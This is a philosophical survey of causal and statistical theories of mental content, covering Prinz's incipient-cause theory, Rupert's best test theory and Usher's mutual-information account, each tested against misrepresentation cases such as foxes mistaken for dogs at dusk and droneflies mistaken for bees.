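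Artiga thinks that even this version fails, because people in other worlds make mistakes too. A world without monarchs may still have viceroys, which look like monarchs and would trigger John's concept. Viceroys are butterflies, so butterflies still cause the concept in that world, and the test doesn't exclude them. (Read literally, it excludes monarchs instead.) In the actual world, Prinz can dismiss viceroys because they didn't cause the concept to form. He can't require the same in other worlds, since there are surely worlds where something else gave John his concept. Considering only what usually causes the concept in those worlds wouldn't help either, because viceroys or toy butterflies might cause it regularly.

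In his 2000 paper, Prinz had a stricter version of covariation, on which Xs must cause C in virtue of being Xs. John would then respond to an insect because it is a monarch, not because it is a butterfly. Artiga objects that if Prinz could use "in virtue of" without explaining it, the phrase alone would determine the concept's content, and he would need neither first causes nor nearby worlds. Prinz does explain it, by requiring either that the insect would not have caused C if it had not been a monarch, or that nothing else was sufficient by law to cause C. But where viceroys are common, if the insect had not been a monarch, it could easily have been a viceroy, and John would have responded in the same way.

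Prinz has a simpler reply, which depends on what it takes for Xs to cause C. Artiga's argument requires only that some butterflies cause C. Prinz seems to require more. In a passage Artiga quotes, he writes that covariation makes his monarch concept refer to monarchs and their mimics but not to butterflies. Perhaps he means that Xs in general must cause C. Butterflies would then fail the condition, because most look nothing like monarchs and would not trigger John's concept. The table compares the two readings, assuming that the first monarch John saw was male.

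| Possible content | Did one cause the concept to form? | Do some cause it in nearby worlds? | Do they generally cause it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Butterfly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Viceroy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Male monarch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The stricter reading excludes butterfly and insect, and the first-cause condition excludes viceroy. This is an improvement, but male monarch remains a candidate because the stricter reading excludes only candidates that are too broad. Prinz could require content to be a natural kind, such as a species, and argue that the males of a species are not a natural kind. But the same problem might arise with a subspecies.

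### A concept formed from Great Danes

The stricter reading also has a problem, which Rice (2013) illustrates in *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality* with the example of Alice, who has met only Great Danes. Her stored images of dogs resemble Great Danes, so a Chihuahua probably won't trigger any of them. Her concept therefore covaries with Great Danes and not with dogs in general, and on Prinz's theory it refers only to Great Danes. The incipient-cause condition can't widen this content and could only narrow it further, since a Great Dane caused the concept to form. Rice adds that the problem also arises for someone who knows many breeds, because they have many dog proxytypes and each may be triggered by a different set of dogs.

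So Prinz's theory has trouble on either reading of the covariation condition. If butterflies can satisfy it when only a few of them cause John's monarch concept, that concept is partly about butterflies. If butterflies must generally cause the concept, it isn't about them, but by the same standard Alice's concept isn't about dogs.

Prinz addressed a similar problem in a 2005 paper, which Rice quotes. A representation of a Pomeranian may not respond to a sheepdog, but it belongs to a mental file with many other dog representations. Encounters with all sorts of dogs reliably lead a person to open the file, and Prinz proposes that everything in the file refers to what the file as a whole detects. Rice objects that the whole file never becomes active at once, so it is unclear what is supposed to covary with dogs. He also sees no explanation of how a single image gets its reference from the file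 it came from. A causal link to the file would not be enough, because the image could then just as well refer to the file itself.

The second complaint seems more serious, since opening a file could be an event that covaries with dogs. But even if Prinz can answer both complaints, the file helps only someone who has stored images of many breeds, and Alice hasn't. And if a Great Dane caused a more experienced person's file to form, then Great Danes satisfy both conditions for that file just as well as dogs do.

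### One concept for two kinds of tree

Artiga's next objection concerns ambiguous concepts. Suppose a hiker has always applied a single concept equally to two kinds of tree, A and B. She has never heard anyone talk about these trees, and the first one she saw was an A. On Prinz's theory, her concept means A, and she has been wrong about every B. Artiga finds this implausible because the hiker has used the concept so consistently for both kinds. It was also luck that she saw an A first, and content should not depend on such luck.

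Prinz has a reply for one class of concepts, which he calls deferential. A person's concept is deferential if she leaves it to experts to settle what it applies to, as most of us do with diseases and metals. Different members of her community may have formed the concept in response to different things, so it can have several incipient causes. For example, people use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and someone who defers to others about jade can have a concept that covers both. If she didn't defer to anybody, as Artiga notes, her concept would mean whichever mineral had caused it to form. The reply doesn't help with the hiker, who doesn't defer to anybody. Prinz must also describe deference without appealing to an intention to mean what the experts mean, or he will have the same trouble that Dretske had with the teacher's intentions.

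Prinz's best reply about the hiker is that the first cause of her concept was an A-or-B. This is true, because every A is an A-or-B, and it gives the right answer. Artiga rejects this reply for two reasons. First, Prinz has no principled ground for preferring the disjunction to the simpler and more natural kind A. Second, if he allows disjunctive causes here, he must allow them everywhere. The water that caused a person's water concept was also H₂O-or-XYZ, and even H₂O-or-unicorn. By the same reasoning, the dog that caused R was a dog-or-fox, so Prinz would lose his solution to the disjunction problem.

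One of Artiga's cases raises much the same problem, though it seems at first to raise a separate one. As a child, John had an accident that damaged his sight, and he has been unable to tell oranges from tangerines ever since. He applies one concept to both, and an orange happened to be its first cause. In most nearby worlds the accident never happened, and only oranges cause the concept, apart from occasional mistakes. Artiga blames the covariation condition for the verdict that John's actual concept means orange. But the verdict would be the same if we considered only worlds where John had the accident. Oranges and tangerines would both trigger the concept in those worlds, and the first cause would still select oranges.

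The complaint about luck is less convincing. Luck also determines whether someone is born on Earth or on Twin Earth, and many philosophers accept that this affects what her water concept is about. But on Earth all of her later encounters are with H₂O too, whereas the hiker's later encounters are split evenly, so a single early tree outweighs hundreds of others.

### The alligator and the crocodiles

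This imbalance is even greater when a concept changes its meaning. Prinz himself considers someone, whom Artiga calls John, who forms a concept when he sees an alligator. By chance, he never sees another alligator, and from then on he applies the concept only to crocodiles. Artiga adds that John may study crocodiles for decades and die an expert on them. On Prinz's theory, the concept still can't mean crocodile, because no crocodile caused it to form. Artiga makes the same point with a child who gets her butterfly concept from a puppet and then applies it to real butterflies for the rest of her life.

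John's expertise could make things worse. If he learns to tell crocodiles from alligators at a glance, alligators will no longer trigger his concept, so they will fail the covariation condition. Since crocodiles still fail the incipient-cause condition, his concept would then not be about anything.

Prinz suggests that at some point John acquires a new concept, which is caused by a crocodile. Artiga answers with a dilemma, using a caiman in place of the alligator. If John gets a new concept the first time he meets a crocodile, then he gets one whenever he meets something of a new kind, and he can never misapply an old one. If he gets it later, it must appear at some exact encounter. For example, he might misapply the old concept to 55 crocodiles and correctly apply a new one to the 56th. Artiga finds it more natural that the meaning changes gradually, but a theory that relies on a first cause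 doesn't allow for that.

The need for an exact point may not refute Prinz's theory, because he could say that it is vague which crocodile started the new concept. Since all the candidates were crocodiles, the concept would mean crocodile whichever one it was. But he still lacks a reason to think that there is a new concept at all. He can't point to a change in content. He could point to a change in the appearances that John's stored images detect, but these change whenever someone learns to recognise a thing in a new way. By that test, if the woman had stored the shape of the distant fox among her images of dogs, she would have formed a new concept with a fox as its first cause, and she would have been right to apply it to the fox.

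Prinz's other response is to accept the result and make it seem less strange. He argues that a tool made to swat flies is still a fly swatter even if its owner only ever uses it as a paperweight or a can opener. Artiga replies that it is a fly swatter because its maker intended it for flies, and Prinz can't appeal to intentions in a naturalistic theory. An artifact can also have more than one function. We are comfortable calling the tool a fly swatter because we can also call it a paperweight, but on Prinz's theory John's concept is only about alligators, not crocodiles.

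Both replies seem right, and together they leave the incipient-cause condition with little support. Artiga complains that Prinz gives no independent reason to think first causes matter so much, and reports David Papineau's view that the requirement is too strong. The condition gives good results when the first cause is typical of those that follow, as it is with water on Earth, but then most of a person's later encounters would select the same content. Prinz could make some of the other cases less damaging by treating the concepts as deferential. Many children first see elephants in picture books, and their concept may be about elephants because other people formed it in response to real ones. That wouldn't explain John's concept if he, like the hiker, defers to nobody.

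### Circularity

Artiga's last objection is that Prinz doesn't explain why trees cause a person's tree concept in nearby worlds. A natural answer is that the concept means tree, but then Prinz is using a fact that depends on content to explain content. Claims about what would have happened are normally true because of facts about the actual world. For example, if Obama had lost the 2012 election, Romney would have become president, because of facts about the candidates and American society. Artiga complains that Prinz doesn't specify which actual facts make it true that trees would cause the concept.

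Prinz's book contains at least the start of an answer. He takes concepts to be detectors, which he says enter into lawful relations with properties "in virtue of their structure", in a passage quoted in *Furnishing the Mind*. A tree triggers a person's tree concept because its trunk and branches match her stored images closely enough to pass a threshold. We can explain this without saying what the images are about. Similarly, a smoke alarm would go off in a slightly different kitchen because of how its sensor works, whether or not the alarm represents anything.

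This seems to answer the objection for ordinary covariation, but not for the test that identifies concepts of kinds. Green monarchs would not match John's stored images, so the structure of his concept doesn't explain why they would still cause it. The obvious explanation is that he thinks of monarchs as a species, whatever they look like, which is a fact about the concept's content. Artiga raises this objection to the tests in particular, arguing that their results hold because of what the concept means. Prinz could appeal instead to John's readiness to store new images once he learns that the green insects hatched from monarch eggs. But John would then rely on beliefs about eggs and offspring, and Prinz would have to explain how those beliefs got their content.

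## Rupert: the kind that most reliably triggers a term

Robert Rupert's best test theory takes all of the hiker's encounters with trees into account, whereas on Prinz's theory only the first tree she saw determines what her concept is about. Rupert thinks of the mental process that leads from seeing a tree to tokening a representation as a test. The representation refers to the natural kind for which the test works best.

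He assumes that people think in a language of thought, a system of inner symbols that combine into thoughts much as words combine into sentences, and he calls these symbols terms. His 1999 paper defends a single principle, BT1, which covers only some of them. It applies to a term t in a person S if:

- t stands for a natural kind;
- t is atomic, so it isn't built out of other natural-kind terms in the way that "male bear" is;
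- S has no intention that fixes t's extension, such as an intention to use t for whatever chemists call gold.

The extension of such a term t consists of the members of natural kind K if and only if members of K cause t in subject S more efficiently than members of any other natural kind do.

Like Prinz, Rupert must be able to identify a representation without mentioning its content. In *On the relationship between naturalistic semantics and individuation criteria for terms*, Rupert (1998) does this using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. He calls a term "horse" only to tell the reader which term he means.

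### Success rates

Rupert measures efficiency by a success rate. For a kind K, a person S, a term t and a time m, it is

(occasions up to m on which members of K caused t in S) / (occasions up to m on which members of K caused any term in S)

A horse that S walks past without noticing causes no term, so it is left out of the denominator and doesn't count against horses. The success rate is therefore a forward probability that considers only the horses that affected S's thinking. If a horse causes several terms at once, the occasion counts once in the denominator, and once in the numerator if t is among them. So if a horse also makes S think of hay and saddles, that doesn't lower the success rate of horses for "horse".

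If members of K have never caused any term in S, the ratio is 0/0, and Rupert stipulates that the success rate is then 0. A person on Earth has never encountered XYZ, the water look-alike, so XYZ has a success rate of 0 for her water term and can't be in its extension. Rupert therefore reaches Prinz's verdict about Twin Earth without giving her first sample of water a special role.

Horses may cause only 5% of a person's "horse" tokenings, because most come from conversation or from trains of thought. Suppose, for illustration, that she has tokened "horse" 10,000 times and that horses caused 500 of these. If horses have caused her to token some term 502 times in all, their success rate for "horse" is 500/502, or 99.6%. If cows have caused her to token some term 1,000 times, and "horse" on three of those, all on dark nights, their rate is 0.3%. Horses have the higher rate, so "horse" refers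 to horses. The other 9,500 tokenings matter only if a natural kind caused them, and then only as part of that kind's own success rate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with a small log of the mental terms, including one called X1, that three kinds of things cause in one creature.

| Kind | Occasions on which it caused some term | Occasions on which it caused X1 | Success rate | Share of the X1 tokenings |
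|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| K2 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 37.5% |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |

X1 refers to K2, although K1 is its commonest cause. A theorist who used backward probabilities would have chosen K1.

With such small numbers, K2 could easily have come out ahead by chance. K1 and K2 together caused X1 on seven of nine occasions. If those seven were distributed at random over the nine, they would include all three of K2's occasions about 42% of the time. Rupert requires the winner's rate to be significantly higher than the others, and he suggests that standards of statistical significance could settle how much higher. K2's lead would not meet any usual standard, so K2 would not win.

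Statistical significance is an odd thing to require here, though. Statisticians use it to judge whether a sample reflects an underlying tendency, but if the past occasions themselves fix the content, they aren't a sample. Rupert seems interested in how strongly K2s tend to cause X1, which includes what they would have done on occasions that never arose. He allows in a footnote that such counterfactual encounters may sometimes be relevant, but doesn't pursue this. Yet his replies to several objections depend on counting only what actually happened.

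### Which terms BT1 covers

Rupert thinks BT1 probably doesn't apply to an adult's term "horse", because most adults have intentions about how to use it. His best candidate for a term it does apply to is an infant's term "object", which guides her in recognising and handling things. She presumably has no intentions about how to use it, but she may well form some if she later studies physics, and a different principle would then apply. BT1 might also cover "human", since infants pay special attention to faces, but Rupert doubts that it covers terms for other species.

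On this view, BT1 fixes the extensions of a few very general terms, and the child uses those terms to fix the extensions of others. Rupert expects further principles, BT2 and so on, to describe how she does this, but he doesn't state them. They would have to explain, for example, how people can rely on experts.

This restriction protects him from many counterexamples, since he can say that an adult's thought about a dog or a pig lies outside BT1's range. But the restriction also keeps the horse example from confirming BT1, because the example only illustrates how BT1 would work if it applied. Rupert admits he has no clear criterion for when an intention is present or how explicit it has to be. Without one, it is hard to say which cases would count against him.

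### Foxes at dusk

BT1 at first handles the case of the woman at the edge of the forest well, if we set the restriction aside. If each of her 200 encounters caused some term in her, the success rates equal the forward probabilities, 90% for dogs and 20% for foxes. R therefore refers to dogs, and she was wrong about all 36 foxes that caused it.

But this works only because she had met many other foxes and recognised them. Suppose the fox at dusk was the first she ever noticed. Foxes would then have caused a term in her only once, and that term was R, so their success rate at causing R would be 100%. Taken literally, BT1 would make R refer to foxes and not to dogs. Rupert's requirement of a significant difference prevents that, since a single occasion can't show that foxes are better or worse than dogs at causing R. But for the same reason, Rupert can't yet say that she made a mistake, even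 though the first time someone mistakes a new kind of animal for a familiar one seems as clear a case of error as any.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in a note that comparing dogs with foxes shows only that R doesn't mean fox, which leaves open whether it means dog-or-fox. The note adds that Rupert could have argued against dog-or-fox as follows. If dogs have a higher success rate than foxes, the rate for the two together must be lower than the rate for dogs, because it is an average of the two. In the woman's case the combined rate is 54/200, or 27%. The note concludes that Rupert may not need to restrict extensions to natural kinds to solve the disjunction problem. Similarly, Roche and Sober show that a theory much like Rupert's, but without the restriction, can yield dog rather than dog-or-fox as the content, although it can't solve the distality problem.

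The averaging argument fails for more contrived classes. Suppose the 36 foxes that caused R were exactly those the woman saw at dusk from far away.

| Class | Occasions on which it caused some term | Occasions on which it caused R | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Foxes seen at dusk from far away | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| Dogs, and foxes seen at dusk from far away | 56 | 54 | 96% |
| Dogs | 20 | 18 | 90% |
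| Dogs and foxes | 200 | 54 | 27% |
| Foxes | 180 | 36 | 20% |

Without the restriction to natural kinds, R would refer to foxes seen at dusk. Rupert makes the same point about horses and cows that look like horses in the circumstances, and he seems right that he needs the restriction.

### Why only natural kinds

Rupert defends the restriction mainly by appealing to what naturalists are trying to do. He imagines two lists. One contains the terms in a person's language of thought, described without mentioning meaning. The other contains the kinds recognised by the non-intentional sciences, such as chemistry and biology, which don't explain things by thoughts or meanings. A naturalist has to define a relation between the two lists that is enough like reference. Cows on dark nights aren't on the second list, so the naturalist doesn't need a reason to exclude them. Being describable in purely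 physical terms isn't enough to put a class on the list. We can describe all the solid objects that have ever shattered a car windscreen in those terms, but no science has any use for that class.

He also argues that psychologists explain more when they assume that natural-kind terms refer to uniform kinds. One could object that they would explain just as much by stipulating that "horse" refers to horses and "cow" to cows, and would not need the best test theory. Rupert's reply seems fair. He says that a list of correct assignments would leave out what the assignments have in common, which a general theory should identify. By contrast, the choice to consider only natural kinds is a single decision about the framework, so there is no set of decisions to unify.

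The restriction means that learning history determines a term's content only from among candidates that scientists already recognise. The woman's history favours foxes at dusk over dogs, but Rupert excludes foxes at dusk because of what biologists study. The restriction may also exclude retinal images, if they don't form a natural kind.

How much the restriction to natural kinds excludes depends on what counts as a natural kind, and Rupert's definition is broad. He includes any kind that is theoretically interesting and useful in a successful non-intentional science, whether or not it appears in a law of nature. Species therefore count, though some philosophers regard them as individuals rather than kinds. If biologists have good reasons to divide organisms into species in more than one way, he is willing to accept each division. He also treats natural properties, such as being an object,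 as kinds.

Rupert is less comfortable with a case that a referee suggested. A male chimpanzee might have an atomic term for female chimpanzees with the swelling that accompanies fertility. These females don't look like a natural kind, but biologists recognise both females and the swelling. Rupert therefore suggests that two natural kinds can overlap to form a third, at least where the natural sciences give a reason to treat the overlap as a kind. He worries that this exposes his theory to counterexamples.

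Puppies are less likely than adult dogs to trigger R, since some of them look like other small animals, so adult dogs have a higher success rate than dogs in general. "Adult" is a legitimate biological category, and biologists have reasons to study adult dogs. If adult dogs count as a kind, R refers only to them, and the woman makes a mistake whenever a puppy triggers R. Rupert could reply that the two rates are too close to separate, but whether they are depends on how often puppies fail to trigger R.

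### Drugs, hearts and questions

A dose of LSD might cause R when no dog is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers Rupert several replies to such cases. Most people never take LSD or have electrodes in their brains, and a cause that has never acted on a person has a success rate of 0. Electrodes also aren't a natural kind. LSD probably is one, but it affects the brain so diffusely that it will cause R on one occasion and different terms on others. Its success rate for R should therefore be low.

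The first reply requires Rupert to ignore counterfactual encounters. The last reply is weaker than it looks because it depends on how long an occasion lasts, which Rupert doesn't say. Suppose someone takes LSD once, and R is among the dozens of terms the drug triggers. LSD's success rate is 100% for R and every other term that occurred if the whole episode counts as one occasion, but tiny if each passing thought counts as one.

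Rupert discusses the heart himself. In his view, a thing causes a person to token a term if she wouldn't have tokened it on that occasion without the thing's effects on her. By this standard, her heart helps to cause every term she tokens. Its success rate for any one term is therefore the share of all her thinking in which that term occurs. If she tokens "dog" on one occasion in a thousand, her heart's success rate for "dog" is 0.1%, and the success rate of dogs is much higher.

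The heart's rate for the term "heart" is just as small. Rupert replies that it doesn't have to be large, as long as it is significantly larger than that of any other kind. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the woman thinks of hearts on one occasion in a thousand, but one strawberry in fifty reminds her of a heart. Strawberries then have a success rate of 2% for "heart" and hearts only 0.1%, unless we count separately the hearts she has seen outside her own body, which Rupert's definition doesn't allow. He can avoid this problem because he thinks that people with such a term usually have intentions that fix its extension, but he had hoped to do without those intentions here.

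The Stanford Encyclopedia's hardest case for Rupert is the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" A small child may have heard it dozens of times and thought of a pig almost every time. She may have seen only a few real pigs and failed to recognise some of them. The question would then trigger her pig term more reliably than pigs do, so the term would refer to the question. The entry assumes that a sentence can be a natural kind in linguistics.

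Rupert could deny this, because his kinds have to come from sciences that don't appeal to meaning. A meaningful sentence wouldn't qualify, and physics doesn't study its particular pattern of sound. He could also say that a child who understands the question already has intentions about animals. But even with the question excluded, if she mistakes most of the pigs she meets for dogs and thinks of a pig the only time she sees a tapir, Rupert has to rely on significance to avoid the conclusion that her term refers to tapirs.

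### Terms for more than one kind

Some terms really do refer to two kinds. In Rupert's full account, a term has a truly disjunctive extension if:

1. Two or more natural kinds have equal or roughly equal success rates for it.
2. No other natural kind has a substantially higher rate.
3. There is a substantial gap between these kinds and the rest.

Someone who can't tell jadeite from nephrite responds to both with the same term, so her term covers both. Rupert can say the same about the hiker. Trees of both kinds trigger her concept almost every time, so it refers to both, whichever she saw first. Prinz could reach this result only for people who defer to others.

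The clause also means that some responses we might want to call errors don't count as errors. A person who always takes shrews for mice has a term that refers to both, so she is never wrong when she applies it to a shrew. Perhaps that is acceptable, since nothing in her past responses distinguishes her from the hiker. The same result is harder to accept for someone who takes nine shrews in ten for mice. Whether the clause gives that result depends on what "roughly" and "substantial" mean, and Rupert doesn't give figures for either.

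Rupert also uses the clause to handle kinds that contain other kinds, which caused trouble for Prinz. Every tiger is a mammal, but "tiger" doesn't refer to mammals, because mammals cause many other terms and so have a low success rate for "tiger". A referee objected that the most typical tigers will have a higher rate than tigers in general. Rupert replies that typical tigers aren't a natural kind. If they were, their rate would be close to that of all tigers, so the clause would put every tiger in the extension. And if the rates were far apart, he sees no psychological explanation that would require "tiger" to cover the less typical tigers.

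The term "mammal" raises the opposite worry. If someone thinks "mammal" whenever she sees a tiger, tigers may trigger the term as reliably as mammals in general do. The clause then includes both tigers and mammals in the term's extension, which is the same as including all mammals, since tigers are mammals.

This answer works less well for people with narrow experience. Alice has met no dogs except Great Danes, and we can suppose that she has never met a wolf or a fox. Her term has the same success rate for Great Danes as for dogs, because the same encounters count for both. So the clause extends the term to all dogs, which is a better result than Prinz's theory gives. But those were also her only encounters with members of the dog family, so the term covers the rest of that family too, including wolves and foxes. If she later meets Chihuahuas and responds to them with some other term, the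 rate for dogs will fall and the extension will shrink towards Great Danes. Rupert accepts this result for BT1 in a similar case involving breeds. He adds that a person who intends "dog" to cover the kind all her samples belong to could still refer to all dogs, under some further principle.

Changes of meaning are easier to describe on Rupert's theory than on Prinz's. Suppose John formed a concept when he saw an alligator and then applied it to crocodiles for decades. If 490 of the 500 crocodiles he has met triggered the concept, crocodiles have a success rate of 98%. Alligators have a rate of 100%, but one encounter can't establish a real difference, so the concept presumably covers both. If he later meets 20 more alligators and recognises each as something else, their rate drops to 1/21, and the same concept is now about crocodiles alone.

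The change can be very slow, however, because old encounters always count towards the rate. Suppose a woman has met 1,000 animals of kind A, all of which caused a certain term, and 1,000 of kind B, none of which did. She then starts using the term only for Bs. After n more encounters with each kind, the rate is 1000/(1000 + n) for As and n/(1000 + n) for Bs. The Bs overtake the As only after another 1,000 encounters with each. Until then, on this theory, she is in error, or at best has a term for both kinds, even though she has used it consistently for years.

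### Males of another species

Godfrey-Smith has argued that neither forward nor backward reliability should always fix content, because an animal's needs determine which is more useful. An animal that can safely attack the wrong prey does well to respond whenever there might be food. But if pregnancy by a male of another species is very harmful to a female, she needs to be nearly certain that a male is of her own species. She can overlook most suitable males, provided there are plenty of them.

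Rupert replies that this doesn't give her term the wrong extension. Males she never notices don't enter the calculation, and even if she misidentifies nine in ten of those she does notice, a success rate of 10% may still be the highest. He then considers a harder case, in which males of another species court her and her mating term responds to them more efficiently than to males of her own. Mating with them does her almost no harm. On BT1, the term now refers to the other species' males. Rupert says the right extension is unclear, since her behaviour still produces offspring, and he asks for an argument that it should be males of her own species.

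Artiga and Sebastián take Rupert to be suggesting that the female may represent males of the other species. They argue against this on the grounds that, unless the state represents males of her own species, it would be hard to explain her behavior or why she has the mechanism. They see the same difficulty when a predator responds more to harmless mimics than to the dangerous insects the mimics resemble.

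The point about the mechanism may not persuade Rupert, because he wants content to explain what creatures can do now, not how their abilities evolved. He also doubts that animals are a good guide to human thought, since people deliberate before they act. In *Representation and mental representation* (2018), he holds that a clash with everyday ideas about content counts against a theory like his only if it leads to some failure in explaining behaviour. In 1999 he still meant the theory to serve everyday explanations in terms of belief and desire.

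But there does seem to be such a failure here. Suppose the other species arrived in the area only last year. Before that, the female's term referred to males of her own species. Once she has met enough of the newcomers, the term refers to them instead, and she makes a mistake every time she chooses a male of her own species. Yet nothing in her has changed, and she responds to her own males exactly as before.

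## Usher: content as the best statistical match

On Rupert's theory, a term refers to the kind of thing that triggers it most reliably. The psychologist Marius Usher keeps this condition and adds that the term must also be a better sign of that kind of thing than any of the person's other representations is, so that the two are each other's best match. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, Usher offers this as an account of primitive concepts. Like Dretske, he starts from the mathematical theory of communication, but he doesn't require any probability to be 1, so he doesn't need a period of perfect performance.

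### Mutual information

Usher's measure is mutual information. Engineers usually average it over everything a channel might carry, but a theory of content needs its value for one representation and one thing, known as pointwise mutual information. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, give the formula:

MI(R; S) = log₂ [P(R and S) / (P(R) × P(S))]

The denominator is how often R and S would occur together if they were independent. If they occur together that often, the fraction is 1 and the mutual information is 0. The mutual information is 1 bit if they occur together twice as often, and −1 bit if they do so half as often.

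P(R and S) equals P(R given S) × P(S), and it also equals P(S given R) × P(R). We can therefore write the fraction in two other ways:

P(R given S) / P(R) = P(S given R) / P(S)

If dogs make R four times as likely as it would otherwise be, R also makes dogs four times as likely.

Usher's first comparison keeps the representation fixed and varies the thing. R must carry more information about S than about any rival thing S*. Using the left-hand form, and dropping the logarithm because it doesn't affect which number is larger, this means that P(R given S) / P(R) is greater than P(R given S*) / P(R). Both sides contain P(R), so it cancels. The second comparison keeps the thing fixed and varies the representation. In the right-hand form, P(S) cancels in the same way. R therefore represents S if and only if:

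1. P(R given S) > P(R given S*) for every rival thing S*.
2. P(S given R) > P(S given R*) for every rival representation R*.

The first condition compares forward probabilities and the second compares backward ones. Dretske had argued that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary, but Usher's conditions need no threshold because they depend only on the order of the probabilities.

Usher's conditions presuppose that R is a representation. Artiga and Sebastián object that Usher doesn't say which states are representations, and that statistics alone couldn't determine this, because anything with causes carries information about them. The objection is fair if the theory is meant to be a complete account of representation, but it doesn't show that Usher assigns the wrong contents to the states that are representations.

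### Dogs among foxes

Usher compares representations with each other, so an example needs at least two. We can call them DOG and FOX, as long as the names serve only as labels. Suppose a woman has 1,000 encounters, of which 5% are with dogs and 50% with foxes, and that nothing else triggers either representation. (The figures are invented.)

| Thing encountered | Encounters | Encounters that produce DOG | Encounters that produce FOX |
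|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dogs | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Foxes | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Everything else | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 360 |

DOG means dog, even though foxes cause 150 of its 190 tokenings. It meets the first condition because 80% of dogs trigger it and only 30% of foxes do. It meets the second because the probability of a dog is 0.21 given DOG and only 0.03 given FOX. By the same method, FOX means fox. So 79% of the woman's DOG tokenings are false, which Dretske's 1981 theory could not allow during the learning period.

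Usher says that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. This summary of his theory can mislead readers who overlook the last clause. Without that clause, DOG would mean fox, since a given DOG tokening most likely came from a fox. Mutual information corrects for how common foxes are. A DOG tokening makes a dog about four times as likely as before, but a fox only about 1.6 times as likely.

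Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, stresses that each comparison needs its own kind of probability. He mentions a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Suppose 1% of the things it meets are predators and the rest are harmless noises. It goes into a state DANGER at 95% of the predators and 60% of the noises, and into a state SAFE otherwise. If we used backward probabilities to choose between things, DANGER would mean harmless noise, because noises cause nearly all its occurrences. If we used forward probabilities to choose between representations, DANGER would represent noises better than SAFE does, because noises trigger it more often. Usher's conditions correctly make DANGER mean predator, because predators are likelier than noises to trigger DANGER, and a predator is likelier given DANGER (1.6%) than given SAFE (0.1%).

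Usher doesn't regard false alarms like these as malfunctions. Brains are noisy, and a system that sorts things under noise will sometimes make mistakes even when it works properly. He contrasts this with theories on which a representation gets its content from an evolved function, which imply that every error is a malfunction.

The first condition also rules out dog-or-fox, by the same averaging argument that applies to Rupert's success rates. But as with success rates, foxes seen at dusk could score higher than dogs on this condition. If none of those foxes triggered FOX, they would meet the second condition too, and DOG would mean fox-at-dusk.

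Rupert avoids this result by allowing only natural kinds as candidates, and Usher needs some restriction too. In his 2004 comment, Usher compares an item with the other kinds that the network knows. If a network knows a kind only when it already has a representation of that kind, this comparison assumes part of what the theory should explain. Heemskerk's *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (2024) also identifies content with the item that shares the most mutual information with the representation, but uses functions to narrow the candidates. An item is eligible only if it could help explain one of the creature's abilities, such as recognising faces. This would probably exclude foxes at dusk, but content would no longer depend on statistics alone.

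### What the second condition adds

Rupert uses only something like the first condition, so he and Usher agree about DOG but can disagree about more general representations. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a group of neurons, MAMMAL, that responds to all kinds of mammals but to dogs most of all. Under the first condition alone, MAMMAL would mean dog. Usher's second condition prevents this, because a dog is more likely to be present when DOG occurs than when MAMMAL does.

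But MAMMAL doesn't then mean mammal. Suppose 95% of dogs trigger it and 90% of mammals in general do. Mammal fails the first condition because dogs trigger MAMMAL at a higher rate, and dog fails the second, so MAMMAL has no content. Usher's theory doesn't guarantee that the category that best matches a representation will also have that representation as its own best match. Rupert would probably count the two rates as roughly equal, and MAMMAL would then cover all mammals.

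Two related theories drop the comparison between representations. Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, begins with a complaint about method. Neuroscientists usually show an animal a known stimulus and record how a neuron responds, which gives them forward probabilities. The animal has to work in the other direction, from the activity of its neurons to what is out there. Eliasmith wants to use both kinds of probability, and proposes that the content of a neuron's responses depends on the set of causes with which they have the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". (He elsewhere excludes some internal states as candidates, in order to deal with the distality problem.)

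Eliasmith also distinguishes the content of a tokening from its referent, the cause that the tokening depends on most in the particular circumstances. In one of his examples, a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal movement also responds when an experimenter flashes several lights in quick succession. The referent is the flashes, but the content is that something is moving at a certain speed, so the neuron misrepresents. The distinction also helps with the woman at dusk. We want to say that she was wrong about that particular animal, but Usher's conditions imply only that DOG means dog.

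Weissglass's greatest surprise reduction theory uses a single comparison. The content of a signal is the event whose probability it raises by the largest factor, and so the event it makes less surprising by the greatest amount. A signal that doesn't raise the probability of any event has no content. Weissglass measures the increase from the event's average probability across all the signals in the system, giving each signal equal weight however rarely it occurs. If he measured it from the event's ordinary base rate, the comparison would be equivalent to Usher's first condition, since P(S given R) / P(S) equals P(R given S) / P(R). In the example, the average probability of a dog across DOG and FOX is about 12%, and DOG raises it to 21%. The average for a fox is 88%, and DOG lowers it to 79%. So DOG means dog on this theory too. Two signals can have the same content, however, which Usher's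 second condition forbids.

### Bees and droneflies

Usher's theory can allow DOG to be false most of the time because dogs still trigger it more reliably than foxes do. If dogs had no such advantage, DOG could not mean dog. Artiga and Sebastián argue that some real representations are triggered no more reliably by what they represent than by other things.

Their example is the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks and flies much like a honeybee. Suppose a predator has a state B that makes it leave bees alone, and that 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies trigger B. If bees make up 40% of these insects and droneflies 60%, then out of every 100 insects, 24 bees and 36 droneflies trigger B. Intuitively, B means bee and is wrong 60% of the time. But bees don't trigger B more reliably than droneflies do, so B fails Usher's first condition for meaning bee.

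When most insects that look like bees are harmless, a predator can benefit from risking an attack on them. Looking like a bee then protects bees less, and they may evolve to look different. If they do, droneflies could trigger B more reliably than bees do, and if B also met the second condition, it would mean dronefly. It would then be hard to explain why the predator refuses harmless food whenever B occurs.

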